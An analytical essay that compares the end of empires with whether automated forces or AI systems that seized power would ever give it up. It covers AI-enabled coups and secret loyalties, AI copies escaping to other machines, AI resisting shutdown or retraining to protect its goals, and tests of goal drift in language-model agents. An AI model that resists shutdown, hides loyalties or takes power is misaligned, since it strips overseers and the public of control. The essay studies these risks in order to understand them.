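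The Mamluks were also badly divided, and rivals deposed or killed many of their roughly fifty sultans. In Mack's theory, such divisions wear down a ruler's political ability to fight. But the Mamluk factions fought over who should rule Egypt, and none gained anything by proposing to leave.

An outside army ended the Mamluks' rule. The Ottoman sultan Selim I defeated them in Syria in 1516 and outside Cairo in January 1517, with far more cannon and handguns than they had. He kept many of the survivors to help govern Egypt, and by the eighteenth century Mamluk households dominated it again. Muhammad Ali, the Ottoman governor, destroyed their power in 1811, when he invited their leaders to a ceremony in the Cairo citadel and had his soldiers kill them.

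## Would automated armies and police free human rulers from these pressures?

The Mamluks bought soldiers whose deaths upset no family in Egypt. A modern government could go further and send hardly anyone, if machines did its fighting, policing and administration. Its human rulers would still have taxpayers, voters and political parties at home, as the British and French governments did in the 1950s, but they would no longer need large numbers of people to carry out their orders.

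### Who could refuse

Many of the people who made it harder to keep an empire did so by refusing to do something the rulers needed.

| Group | What they refused to do | What automated forces would change |
|---|---|---|
| Conscripts | French conscripts would not follow the rebel generals in 1961 | Governments would not need to call them up |
| Officers | Portugal's captains would not go on fighting in Africa | Governments would need far fewer of them |
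| Local police and officials | Indians became less willing to work for British rule | AI could do much of the surveillance and paperwork |
| Workers | Black South Africans went on strike | Nothing, unless machines also did their jobs |
| Taxpayers | About half of French people would not accept higher taxes for Algeria | Nothing directly, and machines might cost more than soldiers |

Remote control is enough to keep soldiers safe. A drone pilot may sit thousands of miles from the fighting, so an aircraft that flew itself would not save any more pilots, as Walsh and Schulzke (2015) point out in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*. But a remote pilot can still refuse to fire, as a tank gunner did in Lisbon in 1974. Rulers would be free of that risk only if AI itself chose and attacked the targets.

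Policing is probably harder to automate than bombing. China built one of the world's most intensive surveillance systems in Xinjiang after 2016, with cameras, checkpoints and software that searched people's phones, but it also recruited tens of thousands of extra police. With more capable AI, a government might need fewer people to act on what the system found.

### The rule with no deaths

If none of the ruler's own people die, d is zero in the earlier rule, and the ruler stays for another year while

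pV + b + L ≥ f

There are no deaths to multiply by w, the political damage from each death, so only money is left on the right side.

| Case | Reasons to stay | Costs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human soldiers, with w = 3 | 12 | 15 | Leave |
| Machines do the same job for the same money | 12 | 6 | Stay |
| Machines are half as likely to end the revolt (p = 0.05) | 7 | 6 | Stay |
| Machines do the same job but cost much more (f = 14) | 12 | 14 | Leave |
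| Machines are very cheap (f = 1) and cannot end the revolt (p = 0) | 2 | 1 | Stay |

Rebels could still win by making the war look endless, but it would be harder. They would have to keep p below 0.04 at f = 6, compared with 0.13 against human soldiers at w = 3. Once the machines cost less each year than the territory is worth, the war is worth continuing even with no hope of winning it.

The example assumes that the rebels cannot hurt anyone in the home country. Rebels who can't kill soldiers may attack civilians there instead, as the FLN attacked police and oil depots in France in 1958. Such attacks may not weaken the ruler's resolve. Chechen fighters took hundreds of people hostage in a Moscow theatre in 2002, but Russia stayed in Chechnya. Some of the home public may also object to what the machines do, which would add a cost for outrage to the right side.

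### Do voters want more wars when machines fight them?

Caverley argues in *Democratic Militarism* that voters in a democracy support more wars when machines replace soldiers. He reasons that a voter with the median income pays little for aircraft and missiles, because richer people pay most of the taxes that buy them, and that she and her family don't have to fight. Economists call it moral hazard when people take greater risks because someone else bears the cost. She may then prefer a method of fighting that is less likely to succeed, as in the third row of the table.

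Caverley (2009), in *The Myth of Military Myopia*, applies the argument to Vietnam. Caverley finds that President Johnson's administration rejected using more soldiers to protect villages because firepower suited what the average voter was willing to pay. The administration understood that firepower would be less effective. Most accounts instead blame the American army for relying on it.

His book reports that democracies took part in fewer than 15 percent of new international military interventions between 1960 and 1989, and in 43 percent of new conflicts between 2000 and 2009. Some of this rise is unsurprising, because there were many more democracies by then. The polls he cites are also mixed. In 1967 only 44 percent of Americans said the Vietnam War had affected their own lives, and more of those people mentioned inflation than casualties. But when the same poll asked what troubled them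 personally about the war, 31 percent mentioned casualties or killing and only 7 percent mentioned the rising cost.

Vietnam is an awkward example of a war fought by machines because more than 47,000 Americans died in combat there, as Caverley (2014) acknowledges in his conclusion. His account of Algeria has a similar problem. French spending on the war rose nearly eightfold between 1955 and 1957, while troop numbers rose two and a half times. He says the army largely shielded its conscripts from the fighting, but conscripts and recalled reservists were about half of the French dead.

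In a roundtable on the book from ISSF, a forum for international security scholars, one reviewer replies that dictators are likely to be even more aggressive, because they can tax the poor or force them into the army. If so, automation would change the behaviour of democracies more than that of dictatorships, since dictators already push most of the burden onto others.

### What the drone experiments found

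The political scientists James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke tested part of this argument with experiments. In early 2015 they showed more than 3,000 Americans a made-up news story about a planned attack in Yemen. Each person read a randomly assigned version in which the attackers used drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops and had one of four aims, such as fighting terrorism or stopping mass killing. Readers supported drone strikes more than ground attacks whatever the aim, but the difference was small, about as large as the usual difference in support between men and women.

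Walsh and Schulzke (2018) repeated the test in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, using a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and 1,202 people recruited online. In the representative sample, the odds of giving the attack the strongest support were 28 percent lower when it used ground troops than when it used drones. For example, if 40 in 100 people strongly supported a drone strike, about 32 would strongly support the same attack by ground troops. Support for attacks by piloted aircraft did not differ significantly from support for drone strikes. People expected fewer Americans to die if drones were used, but they didn't expect drones to be more successful or to kill fewer civilians.

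In another experiment, 1,000 people each chose five times between two proposed attacks that differed in several ways. Whether an attack used drones or ground troops affected their choices less than a high risk to civilians or a good chance of success. In a further test, contrary to Caverley, the availability of drones did not make people willing to back missions that were likely to fail. People were also more upset by civilian deaths when they had expected a precise attack, so more accurate weapons could increase public outrage.

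Even the modest preference for drones may arise partly because readers who are told that a president has chosen drones guess that the mission is unusually dangerous for soldiers. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh, 2020) reports three new experiments in which the weather determined the choice of weapon. In these experiments, support for drones and ground troops was the same.

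All of these experiments asked Americans about starting an attack. None asked whether people would tolerate ten years of ruling a foreign population by machine, which is much closer to the question about empire. The long American drone campaign in Pakistan offers some evidence on that. The United States made hundreds of strikes there under presidents of both parties, and Congress rarely objected. But the United States was trying to kill militants and did not have to collect taxes or run courts there.

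### Ukraine

The war in Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 has been the largest test of unmanned weapons so far. Ukraine made more than a million drones in 2024, and by 2025 its officials attributed most Russian casualties to them. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured a Russian position, and the soldiers in it, using only drones and ground robots.

Drones made it very dangerous to move near the front, but Ukraine still needed infantry to hold the ground. It lowered the minimum age for its call-up from 27 to 25 in 2024, and by the autumn of 2025 its prosecutors had opened more than 200,000 cases against soldiers for desertion or leaving their units without permission. The drones themselves needed pilots, mechanics, spare parts (many of them from China) and constant changes to get around jamming, and each side hunted the other's pilots.

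Russia reduced the political damage from deaths in another way. When it called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of people left the country. Afterwards it relied mostly on prisoners and on volunteers who signed up for large bonuses. Its losses remained enormous, but fewer of the dead were men forced to serve, whose families might have protested. In the rule's terms, Russia lowered w and raised f while d stayed high. Ukraine's experience up to the end of 2025 suggests that an army with very large numbers of drones can still be short of people. That experience is less relevant to a weak insurgency without drones, which would be much easier for machines to fight.

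### Armies that cannot mutiny

The consequences would be larger if AI could do everything that soldiers and officials do. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They distinguish two ways people inside a state could overthrow it. Essential supporters such as the army could launch a coup or let one succeed, or rebels could win even though those supporters stayed loyal. They argue that automating the supporters would eliminate the first danger if the AI systems reliably pursued the regime's goals. The second would be implausible if the regime were much stronger than its population.

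The fall of Caetano and the failure of the Moscow coup of August 1991 fit their first case well, because too few armed men would fight for the people giving the orders. Loyal machines might have saved Caetano, or let the plotters in Moscow win. But most of the other governments that gave up colonies faced neither a coup nor a rebel victory. Macmillan and Gorbachev gave up territories while their armies still obeyed them, and replacing those armies with machines would not by itself have changed their minds.

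Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, ask how a small group might take power in the first place, even in an established democracy. They think the likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. They identify three dangers:

- Leaders could make a workforce of AI systems loyal to themselves personally, instead of to the law or the institution.
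- Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that other people then use without knowing about it.
- A few people could get exclusive use of AI that is better than any human expert at designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers.

Automation could remove a restraint on generals who want to keep a colony, as well as on politicians who do. If General Challe had commanded automated forces that obeyed only him in 1961, he would not have needed conscripts and might have kept Algeria against the wishes of de Gaulle and most French voters.

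Davidson and colleagues recommend that independent checkers look for secret loyalties in AI and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers, so that no single supplier can control them all. Designers could also make military AI refuse illegal orders, which would restore something like the Lisbon gunner's choice. People would have to insist on these safeguards before machines replaced soldiers and police, because afterwards they would have much less bargaining power.

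*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) extends the argument from soldiers to workers. Elites have always needed other people to produce wealth and to fight. If AI and robots could do both, elites would have less reason to pay for public education or accept democracy, and in the worst case might see no reason for most people to exist. Carvalho, an economist, calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but disastrous outcome, and compares it to what colonialism did to indigenous societies. The settler states reasonably support this comparison, because indigenous people had the least power where settlers did not need their labour. In this scenario taxpayers would also lose their influence, since the government could fund itself from what the machines produced.

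### What would still hold rulers back

As long as elections continued, voters could turn against an occupation even if none of their own people died in it. They might object to its expense or to what the machines were doing. They would probably follow it less closely, though, and fewer of them would have a personal reason to protest.

The rulers' own opinions would also remain, and these did more than casualties to end the empires. Casualties were not the reason for the Soviet retreat from Eastern Europe in 1989 or the British withdrawal from the Gulf, so reducing them to zero would have changed little in either case.

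Some ministers gave up colonies because they feared a war that had not started. With automated forces, Belgium's ministers might well have fought to keep the Congo. British colonial secretary Iain Macleod's fear of "terrible bloodshed" in Africa probably included African deaths, which machines would not have prevented.

The American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021 is a more recent test. No American soldier died in combat there between February 2020 and the last days of the withdrawal, and the United States had armed drones and complete control of the air. President Joe Biden withdrew the troops anyway. However, the Taliban had mostly stopped attacking them because the United States had promised to leave. Biden argued that staying would mean fighting the Taliban again, so he expected American combat deaths to resume if the troops stayed.

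Rival elites would still compete for money and power. Whoever built, repaired or updated the machines could threaten to stop, much as officers once could. Rulers could reduce this dependence by having AI do the maintenance as well, but then they would rely on AI for nearly everything. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong points out that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and can't easily use people to control it, which would make it easier for AI systems with goals of their own to take power from that person.

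## Would AI systems in power have an equivalent of the home country?

If AI systems took power from the people who relied on them, no voter or minister could make them withdraw. Their rule could end the way British or Soviet rule did only if something else played the role that the home country plays in an empire.

A home country did several separate jobs, and AI controllers might have an equivalent for some of them but not others.

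| What the home country supplied | Example |
|---|---|
| A safe place to withdraw to | British officials in India could go back to Britain |
| A limited stake | France prospered after losing Algeria |
| People who bore the cost | French taxpayers and the families of conscripts |
| Personnel who could die or refuse | Portugal's captains |
| Turnover among leaders | Gorbachev succeeded men who had approved of invading Czechoslovakia |
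| Other uses for the same resources | De Gaulle wanted soldiers and money for Europe and nuclear weapons |

Much of the argument that AI rule could last comes from Forethought, which thinks that institutions run by AI could pursue the same goals for at least millions of years. Here, an AI system has a goal if it systematically picks actions that are good at achieving it, whether or not it feels anything. But Forethought is discussing aligned AI, which pursues the goals people intended, and it sets aside the world after an AI takeover. Its points about ageing would also apply after a takeover, but its points about loyalty are less secure there, because AI controllers that didn't follow their makers' intentions might not know how to make their own successors loyal.

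### Somewhere to go

AI systems need computers, electricity and repairs, but they can copy themselves from one set of machines to another. A system that stopped governing one country could keep running in another, so in this respect it could retreat more easily than a colonial official could.

France could leave Algeria safely because Algeria could not threaten Paris. AI systems that governed the whole world would have nowhere outside it to withdraw to. If they gave up power, they would have to keep some territory for themselves and rely on people not to attack it. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, suggests that settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack, and offers this as a reason why governments there could last indefinitely. If he is right, such settlements would also give AI systems a refuge where they had little to fear.

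Even a complete withdrawal of this kind might not give people back control of the future. Algerians won control of Algeria in 1962, but had no say in how France was run afterwards. If AI systems withdrew to territory of their own, people would likewise govern only whatever was left. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats a similar outcome as likely, in which people survive, perhaps in great comfort, while AI systems take nearly all the matter and energy in the reachable universe. The essay still calls this permanent disempowerment, because people could never get the resources to become the equals of the systems in charge.

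### What they would lose by leaving

Even without a survival instinct, an AI system would have a reason to avoid shutdown, because it would probably achieve less of its goal once people had switched it off. People who regained power could also retrain it, or build new AI systems with different goals, which might threaten it more than any human army. So AI rulers would probably have as much at stake as the settlers in Rhodesia, who had no home country to fall back on, and L in the earlier rule for a ruler's decision would be large.

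An AI system with copies in many places would lose little by giving up one country, but it could lose a great deal by giving up all of them, since people could then hunt for the remaining copies. Some AI systems might care only about their current task and lose nothing by handing over power when they finished it. But such systems are less likely to take power, or to hold it for long.

People could also try to reassure AI controllers, as negotiators in South Africa reassured whites, but guarantees expire. In Zimbabwe the ten-year protection for white farmers' land had expired by 2000, when the government began taking over most of their farms. A system that expected to run for centuries would have good reason to doubt a promise that people's grandchildren could break. Forethought suggests that parties who distrust each other could make lasting agreements by designing AI systems together and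 giving them the power to enforce the compromise. That might satisfy the controllers, but it would leave enforcement to AI.

### Who would pay

Taxpayers helped to end empires because they paid for them, mostly gained little from them and could make trouble for the government. If one AI system ruled through thousands of copies with the same goal, no copy would be in the taxpayers' position. But copies don't necessarily have the same interests. Forethought notes that copies of a human mind could come into conflict because each would want its own happiness, and AI systems that sought resources for themselves might come into conflict too.

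AI controllers might also be many different systems, built by rival companies and governments. No state has governed most of the world, and few industries have one firm with four-fifths of sales. It would be surprising if AI systems of similar strength suddenly merged into one ruler. They might prefer trading and making laws to fighting, because war is wasteful and the attacker may lose. Some of them could then be contributing to a system of control that mainly benefited others, and they might support people who wanted to end it, much as the United States helped Indonesia against the Dutch.

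Rivalry among rulers has often made things worse for the ruled, however. In the 1880s, competition between European states sped up the conquest of Africa. At a conference in Berlin, those states agreed on rules for claiming African territory and consulted no Africans. Rival AI systems could make a similar bargain. They would also share an interest in preventing people from building new competitors, even if they agreed on little else.

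### Who could refuse

AI controllers would have no soldiers to mourn, so d in the earlier rule would be zero, as it is for a government with automated forces. Refusal is harder to rule out. One AI system might decline to carry out another's orders, either because its training gave it different goals or because its goals changed as it learned. Forethought suggests several precautions an institution could take. It could frequently reset its systems to a state it had already tested, have less experienced copies check the work of copies that had learned more, and let several systems vote. If five systems vote and each has an independent 1 percent chance of going astray, the chance that a majority goes astray is about 1 in 100,000.

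That figure assumes that the five go astray independently. An argument that changed one copy's behaviour would probably change the others' too, since they are nearly identical. Rule by copies might therefore be very steady for a long time and then change everywhere at once. Forethought proposes guarding against this by giving each copy a different account of the evidence. An institution that feared change enough could also keep its systems from seeing any argument that tended to unsettle them. Portugal's censors tried something similar, but General Spínola turned against the war because of what he saw while fighting it.

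AI controllers would also depend on people for some time, unless machines already did all the necessary work when the controllers took power. Data centres need repair workers and a steady supply of electricity. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. Workers at these sites could strike, as South African miners did, and would be much harder to replace than the miners were.

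AI rulers' need for human workers is probably the most useful equivalent of the home country that people would have, but it might not last long. Britain ruled parts of India for nearly two centuries before enough Indians withdrew their cooperation to make the country ungovernable. Many had served the British willingly for pay and status, and AI rulers could offer people the same. The people of an empire could take generations to organize because their rulers went on needing them, but people under AI rule would have to organize before machines could run the mines, power stations and factories alone.

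### Leaders who do not die

Some of the change in elite opinion about empire came from one generation replacing another. Gorbachev was 54 when he became Soviet leader, after his predecessor died at 73.

Karnofsky thinks no ruler has managed to fix a society in place largely because rulers died, their heirs had other ideas, and new generations grew up with different values. Governments also could not watch everything their subjects did, droughts or shortages upset their plans, and many rulers wanted to improve things rather than freeze them. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten tried to stop his people from worshipping any god but the Aten, and gave his monuments names that promised they would last forever. After his death the old religion returned, and later Egyptians demolished many of his monuments.

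Karnofsky argues that advanced technology could remove nearly all of these sources of change. He mainly means digital people, which are software versions of human minds, but he says misaligned AI could have the same effect. Neither would need to age. He is not confident in this claim, which he presents as one of the two weakest points in his argument that this century may be the most important in history.

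Death may matter less than he suggests. Forethought cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that without ageing the average dictator would have held power for only about four more years, which suggests that most fall for other reasons. But Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, judged that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Both could be right, because succession matters most for regimes strong enough to outlive their founders.

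The economist Caplan asked whether totalitarian states had been short-lived by nature or by luck. In a summary for the economics website Econlib (2005), he argued that such a regime lasts only if its next leaders still believe in it. While freer countries exist, it must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn demoralizes them. Soviet party members lost faith partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. Caplan concluded that the great dangers were any technology that solved the problem of succession and any move towards world government. In another Econlib post (2008), he guessed that there was a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand years.

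AI controllers would not die, but more capable systems might still succeed them. Each upgrade would hand power to a system whose goals might differ from theirs. They could avoid that risk by not upgrading, but only if they had no rivals. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that early AI systems might pause the development of more powerful ones because they would not know how to make those systems safe for anyone, including themselves. A reader replies that any real AI would continue, since it need not be attached to its current values as humans are.

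Caplan's dilemma would apply to AI controllers only if a society outside their control survived. Karnofsky thinks rivalry between societies is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove, but he gives reasons why it might disappear. Whoever first built AI that could automate science might turn a lead of a few months into the equivalent of a lead of several centuries, and the major powers might agree to divide up space and leave each other alone.

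An outside society would also have to look better to the rulers by their own standards. Soviet officials could envy Western shops because they wanted the same goods. AI systems might be impressed by a rival that left people free only if it achieved more than they did, which would become unlikely once people contributed little to the economy. Outsiders can also force change without persuading anyone. Japan had almost given up guns during its long isolation, and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

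### Could their goals drift?

AI rulers could lose interest in ruling even if no successors replaced them. Forethought points out that digital copying can preserve a goal exactly, but the system still has to learn about a changing world. If its goals are mixed up with the rest of its knowledge, as human values seem to be, learning may change them. The meanings of the words in a goal can also change, so a system built to "preserve democracy" would have to decide what that meant in conditions its designers did not foresee.

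Drift in AI systems' goals would help people only if it went in the right direction. Opinion in Paris and London moved towards self-determination because the colonized argued for it in terms the colonizers already accepted for themselves. AI systems trained on human writing will have learned those arguments, but they may have no tendency to act on them. Drift could just as easily make them harsher or indifferent.

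The controllers could try to prevent drift by forbidding all new technologies and ideas, but their subjects would keep looking for ways around a system that had stopped adapting. A system can change its methods while keeping its goal, though, and Forethought thinks that loyal AI could so outnumber everyone else that close surveillance would be easy.

Over long periods, small chances of change add up. If there were a 1 percent chance each year that AI controllers would give up power, their rule would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and about 1 chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. For their rule to be permanent, the yearly chance would have to keep shrinking. If it started at 1 percent and halved every fifty years, their rule would have a 48 percent chance of never ending. These numbers are only illustrative, but Forethought expects something like the second case, in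 which a dominant institution could first make itself stable for a few decades and then use those decades to make itself more stable.

### Better uses for the same machines

Controlling people takes computers that could be doing other work. For AI controllers, f in the earlier rule would mostly be the value of that work. If there were no deaths and no open revolt, they would stay another year as long as b + L was at least f.

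| Situation | Benefit (b) | Loss from leaving (L) | Cost (f) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People still do work the controllers need | 10 | 5 | 6 | Stay |
| People are useless to them and harmless | 0 | 0 | 1 | Leave |
| People are useless but could build a rival AI | 0 | 50 | 1 | Stay |

The middle case is the hopeful one. Once superintelligent AI had no use for people, it would have no reason to exploit them. According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, keeping people alive and well would then take very little of its resources, so even a weak concern for human welfare, perhaps picked up from human writing, would be enough for it to do so.

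Some readers of the essay question how safe this would be. One thinks the balance is fragile, since AI that valued people slightly less would let them die out, and AI that valued them slightly more would share power with them. Another argues that for AI systems that wanted all the sun's energy, leaving enough light for Earth would be about as small a sacrifice as a couple of dollars is for a billionaire, but billionaires don't hand out a couple of dollars to everyone who could use them. Others answer that people do spend something on saving endangered species, and that a similar share of an AI civilization's resources would be enough to preserve humanity.

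The rule is too narrow here because it compares only staying with leaving. A ruler that did not need the people could also take their land, as settlers did in Australia and the United States. De Gaulle's wish to spend France's money elsewhere helped Algerians because what he wanted was not in Algeria. AI controllers might want Earth's land, minerals and energy for their other projects, which would give them a reason to push people aside.

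The controllers could also withdraw from most of government and keep only the part that mattered to them. Forethought thinks a dominant institution might need only enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival of similar strength or settling space on their own. People could then run their own schools, courts and parliaments. Britain similarly planned to keep its base in Aden after independence, but gave it up once holding it was no longer worth the trouble. A ban on building AI might take much less effort to enforce than the base took to hold, and people could not challenge the controllers while the ban lasted.

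### When nobody is in charge

All of this assumes a ruler that could decide to leave. Attlee could set a date for leaving India, and Gorbachev could keep his troops in their barracks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a loss of control in which no person or system could make that decision. No AI system would need to seize power or even want it. People would hand over one task after another because AI did it better or more cheaply.

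Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people largely because they depend on them. Businesses serve people because people have money, and people have money mostly because businesses need their work. In the United States, workers have received around 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Governments likewise need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that could live off taxes on AI to states that live off oil, which tend to give their citizens less say because they don't need to tax them.

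Each step would make sense to whoever took it. A company that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to one that didn't, and a government that did so would fall behind its rivals. Young people would have less reason to learn skills they expected AI to take over, so fewer could do the work if AI stopped. Remedies could also cause new problems. If the state taxed AI companies and shared out the money, for example, people would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them.

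Under these conditions there is no home country whose public could tire of ruling. The people who would have to decide to leave would be the people who had lost control, and leaving would mean giving up cheap goods, good medical advice and perhaps their incomes. Kulveit and colleagues draw a parallel with Indigenous cultures in North America, where artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever while their peoples have little influence on the states they live in. People under AI rule might not feel ruled, whereas colonized peoples could usually point to a governor and a flag, which helped them organize.

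In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens people, and so include feedback that speeds the process up but none that slows it down. He expects strikes, political movements and perhaps violence. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. He sees early signs of similar resistance to AI in the American screenwriters' strike of 2023, hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage AI training data. He also expects an opposing bloc of "AI-loyalists", people whose living depends on the AI industry.

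Jedlička also doubts that the loss of control would be the same everywhere, because the United States, China and the European Union have very different institutions. This is probably his most useful point about whether the loss would be permanent. If some countries kept people in charge, the others could compare themselves with them and possibly turn to them for help. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that countries that keep people in charge lose out to competitors that don't. That depends on how large an advantage countries would gain by handing over control, which nobody yet knows.

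Jedlička is right that the public probably won't stay passive, but they might not win. As he says, the direct effect of the machine-breaking was short-lived. In the empires, resistance worked best where the rulers needed something the resisters could withhold, and the process Kulveit and colleagues describe steadily reduces what people can withhold. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades or permanently, and that people could still lose control of AI for good. His argument therefore gives more reason to expect a struggle while people are still needed than to expect a later one to succeed.

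### What people would need to have kept

If AI systems gave up power or stopped working, people would regain control only if they could still run a society. Colonized peoples usually could, because most still lived on their own land, grew their own food and greatly outnumbered the settlers. Many also had parties or armies ready to form a government.

The Belgian Congo shows what happens when one of these is missing. At independence in June 1960 it had fewer than thirty university graduates and no African army officers. Soldiers mutinied within a week, most Belgian officials fled, and the richest province announced that it was seceding. Years of war followed, but Belgium did not get its colony back. Most Congolese were farmers who could live without the Belgian administration, and the United Nations sent troops and technicians.

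A lack of skills might be a more serious problem after AI rule. A population that had relied on AI for two generations might have few people who could run a power grid, treat an infection or repair a water plant. The technology might also have changed so much that the old skills no longer applied. When Guinea voted for immediate independence from France in 1958, French officials left within weeks and took equipment and files with them. Guinea got through it with help from Ghana and the Soviet bloc. If AI systems left the whole world at once, there would be no outside country to help, unless some countries had never handed over control.

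Land and supplies matter for the same reason. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and that markets might stop maintaining the supply chains people need to live. If the AI systems then withdrew, cities would be free but without food.

People would also need to be numerous and organized enough to govern. Aboriginal Australians were too few to win back their country, and Angola's rival independence movements fought each other for most of the 27 years after the Portuguese left. Organization might be the hardest thing to keep under AI rule, because rulers worried about rivals would have good reason to break up any group that could replace them.

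## Do today's AI systems give up under cost and pressure?

No AI system has ruled a population, so there is no direct evidence of whether one would give up ruling. The nearest evidence comes from tests on language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Researchers have studied whether these models abandon a goal under pressure, keep funding failing projects, or back down in a simulated war. Many of the tests use agents, language models that can take actions over many steps, such as searching a database or buying shares.

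If an AI system governed a province and left after rebels doubled the expense of holding it, it would be responding to cost. But the system might also spend a year reading petitions, start to treat the petitioners' wishes as its instructions, and leave even though the expense had not risen. This would be goal drift, a gradual change in what the system pursues. Only a withdrawal that follows rising costs resembles war-weariness, but researchers have developed better tests for goal drift than for that kind of withdrawal.

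### Goal drift

To measure drift, researchers give an agent a goal, pressure it for a long time towards another goal, and record how far its actions move. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund and told each one either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. No share served both goals. Each step represented three months of trading. The agent received news of rival funds doing better, emails from unhappy investors and employees, and distracting technical questions. None told it to change its goal. If it began to drift anyway, it received articles praising the new strategy.

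The drift score, which has a maximum of 1, compares this run with one without such pressure. If the agent put 80 percent of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60 percent with it, the score is 0.2.

All four models in the study (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) drifted from their goal within 30 steps when the instructions simply stated it. Their drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Most of the drift disappeared when the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other.

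Bad financial results put pressure on the agents with the emissions goal, which is the closest this study comes to rising costs. The agents with the profit goal faced pressure from people worried about environmental damage, and they drifted further from their goal. Arike and colleagues could not tell whether the models favored the environment or the messages about it were more persuasive. But they noticed that pressure worked best when it appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, qualities that developers train into models. So these models may have been more easily swayed by moral arguments than by financial losses.

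In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch, even when the temporary phase lasted 64 steps and produced as much text as a short novel. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. The agents were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy ones they shouldn't have.

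Arike and colleagues attribute the drift mainly to pattern-matching, a model's tendency to continue whatever it finds in the record of its earlier actions. When they replaced that record with meaningless filler of the same length, the agents drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they filled it with examples of the agent answering in nonsense, drift increased with the number of examples. They call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If they are right, long experience of ruling might make an AI system more likely to go on ruling, since its record would consist mostly of decisions to stay, whereas a long war often makes a human public less willing to continue.

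Newer models drift less from their assigned goals. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the profit test with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o mini showed practically no drift. The researchers then had each model continue, for ten more steps, a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Several newer models adopted the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. An AI system that took over from another might therefore continue its predecessor's policy, whether that was to hold on or to withdraw.

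Menon and colleagues also simulated a hospital emergency room. The agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages urged it to treat the sickest first. At each step, every critical patient had a 20 percent chance of dying. Most of the newer models kept largely to the insurance rule for 45 steps. Their persistence doesn't suggest that conscience would make such systems give up power. The deaths did not set back the agent's assigned goal, so the test is closer to Merom's question about brutality than to his question about a country's own casualties. The models may have recognized the exercise as a test, and their written reasoning sometimes mentioned that possibility.

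### Failing investments

People often keep paying for a failing project because they have already spent so much on it. Economists call this the sunk-cost fallacy, and psychologists call the resulting behaviour escalation of commitment. A government that thinks this way will fight on rather than withdraw, to justify the deaths of its soldiers.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested OpenAI's o4-mini with a classic business exercise. The model played an executive who had put $10 million into one of a company's two divisions and now had another $20 million to split between them. On average, it gave the first division $14.4 million if the earlier investment had gone well and $4.7 million if it had gone badly. People in the original experiment spent most on a failing division when they had chosen it themselves, but the model gave slightly less to a failing division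 it had chosen than to one it hadn't. As an adviser, it never supported an executive who wanted to reinvest in the failing division.

Another version made the executive's own future depend on the failing division. He had championed it for more than twenty years, and his stock options were tied to it. He was also going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. The model gave the failing division an average of 69 percent of a $50 million budget. Barkett and colleagues treat this as escalation of commitment, but an executive with those stock options would also have a selfish reason to support the division. In terms of the earlier rule for a ruler's decision, the prompt raised L, the value of what leaving would forfeit. The model behaved somewhat like a settler government, though it was playing a character whose interests the researchers had written.

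Other studies of sunk costs disagree:

- Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in the open model gpt-oss-120B. In people, money already spent raises the share who continue by about 35 percentage points.
- *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Malberg and colleagues in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs.
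- *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave search agents records of dead ends and compared how readily they changed strategy. It did not detect any effect of where the dead ends had come from.

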